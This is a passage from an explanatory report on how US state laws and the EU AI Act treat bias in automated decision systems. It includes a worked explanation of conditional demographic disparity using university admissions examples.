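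Texas took the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Statistics can still support other evidence, such as an email about keeping a group out. But a company that finds a large gap between groups in its hiring model's results and keeps using the model has not clearly broken this law, so the law gives companies little reason to test for such gaps. Workers in Texas can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII.

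### The EU's duties on data and bias

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Systems used in welfare decisions are also on the list, so a successor to Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be covered. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, the Act's term for developers, must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

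Representative data can still lead to unfair decisions, since a complete record of a firm's past hiring includes any prejudice in it. Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, a less noticed requirement that is more useful here. A developer that had to write down that medical costs measure illness might have checked whether they did. The US rule on clinical tools, by contrast, requires hospitals to look at a tool's inputs. The AI Act also requires technical documentation to include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, but the provider chooses them.

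Testers need to know people's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups, but EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not data on sex, age or nationality. Article 10 of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process the restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, as well as other AI systems, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

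The conditions for using sensitive data remain strict. As DLA Piper explains, a company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must limit any re-use. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Many European employers have never asked applicants about their ethnicity, so they have no ethnicity data to test with. Estimating ethnicity from names, as American lenders do, would probably also count as processing sensitive data.

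The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

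One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so the standard on bias could determine in practice what Article 10 requires. That standard, prEN 18283 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, was still a draft when the European Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report from 2021, describes demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity but doesn't require any of them.

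| Text | Main duty | Fairness measure named |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law | Reasonable care, impact assessments | None |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, explanation, human review | None |
| Colorado's draft insurance rule | Statistical tests by estimated race | Adjusted gaps in approval rates and prices |
| Texas's law | No intentional discrimination | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examine data and reduce bias | None |

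### Indirect discrimination and conditional demographic disparity

Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, so its meaning depends on older equality directives. These distinguish direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory, regardless of intent, if it puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directives don't specify how to measure the disadvantage or how large it must be, and the courts have not set a threshold.

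The result can be uncertain, as in *Seymour-Smith*, a British case about a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said this gap did not appear large enough on its face, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. Britain's highest court then decided by a majority that the gap was large enough, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

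The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell argued from cases like this one that software cannot apply EU discrimination law automatically, because judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a gap matters and what justifies it. In 2021 the three proposed a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, that companies could report and judges could interpret. They chose it because it compares both the people a rule benefits and the people it harms, as they thought the Court of Justice preferred. Unlike equalized odds, it also requires no labels, so it does not treat past decisions as correct.

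Demographic disparity is a group's share of the rejected people minus its share of the accepted people:

$$DD = P(G=a \mid \hat{Y}=0) - P(G=a \mid \hat{Y}=1)$$

It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. The conditional version calculates $DD$ separately among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the job they applied for. Amazon's testing software, SageMaker Clarify, averages the results, weighting each set of people by its size:

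$$CDD = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,DD_i$$

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department X | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Department Y | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 35% | 60% |

The university accepts 52% of men and 28% of women overall, with an impact ratio of 0.54 and a demographic disparity of 25 points. But department X accepts 60% of each sex and department Y accepts 20% of each, so the conditional disparity is zero. The whole gap arises because most women applied to department Y, which rejects most applicants.

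Conditioning can also expose a gap that the overall rates hide. If department X accepted 16 of 20 men and 48 of 80 women, and department Y accepted 32 of 80 men and 4 of 20 women, the overall acceptance rate would be 52% for women and 48% for men. Yet in each department the rate for women would be 20 points lower than for men, and the conditional disparity would be 14 points. Because the conditional disparity is an average, a gap against women in one department can cancel a gap against men in another, so testers should also check each department's figures.

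The main objection is that the choice of conditions can hide discrimination. A zero in the university example clears the admissions staff in each department, but not the university if it gave department Y few places because women apply there, or if its recruiters steered women away from department X. At Duke Power before 1965, a comparison of pay within departments would have found no racial disparity, because the company confined its Black employees to the low-paid Labor Department.

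A company that tries enough conditions will probably find some that shrink its gap, and if it uses so many that each set contains only one person, nobody is left to compare. For a related reason, Upstart's monitor refused to adjust for credit records: it wanted to test the lender's existing criteria. Colorado's draft insurance rule limits the problem by fixing a short list of adjustments in advance. Wachter and her co-authors leave the choice of conditions to judges, but a developer has to make it before any case reaches court. Reporting the gap with and without the conditions would at least show a judge how much they reduced it.
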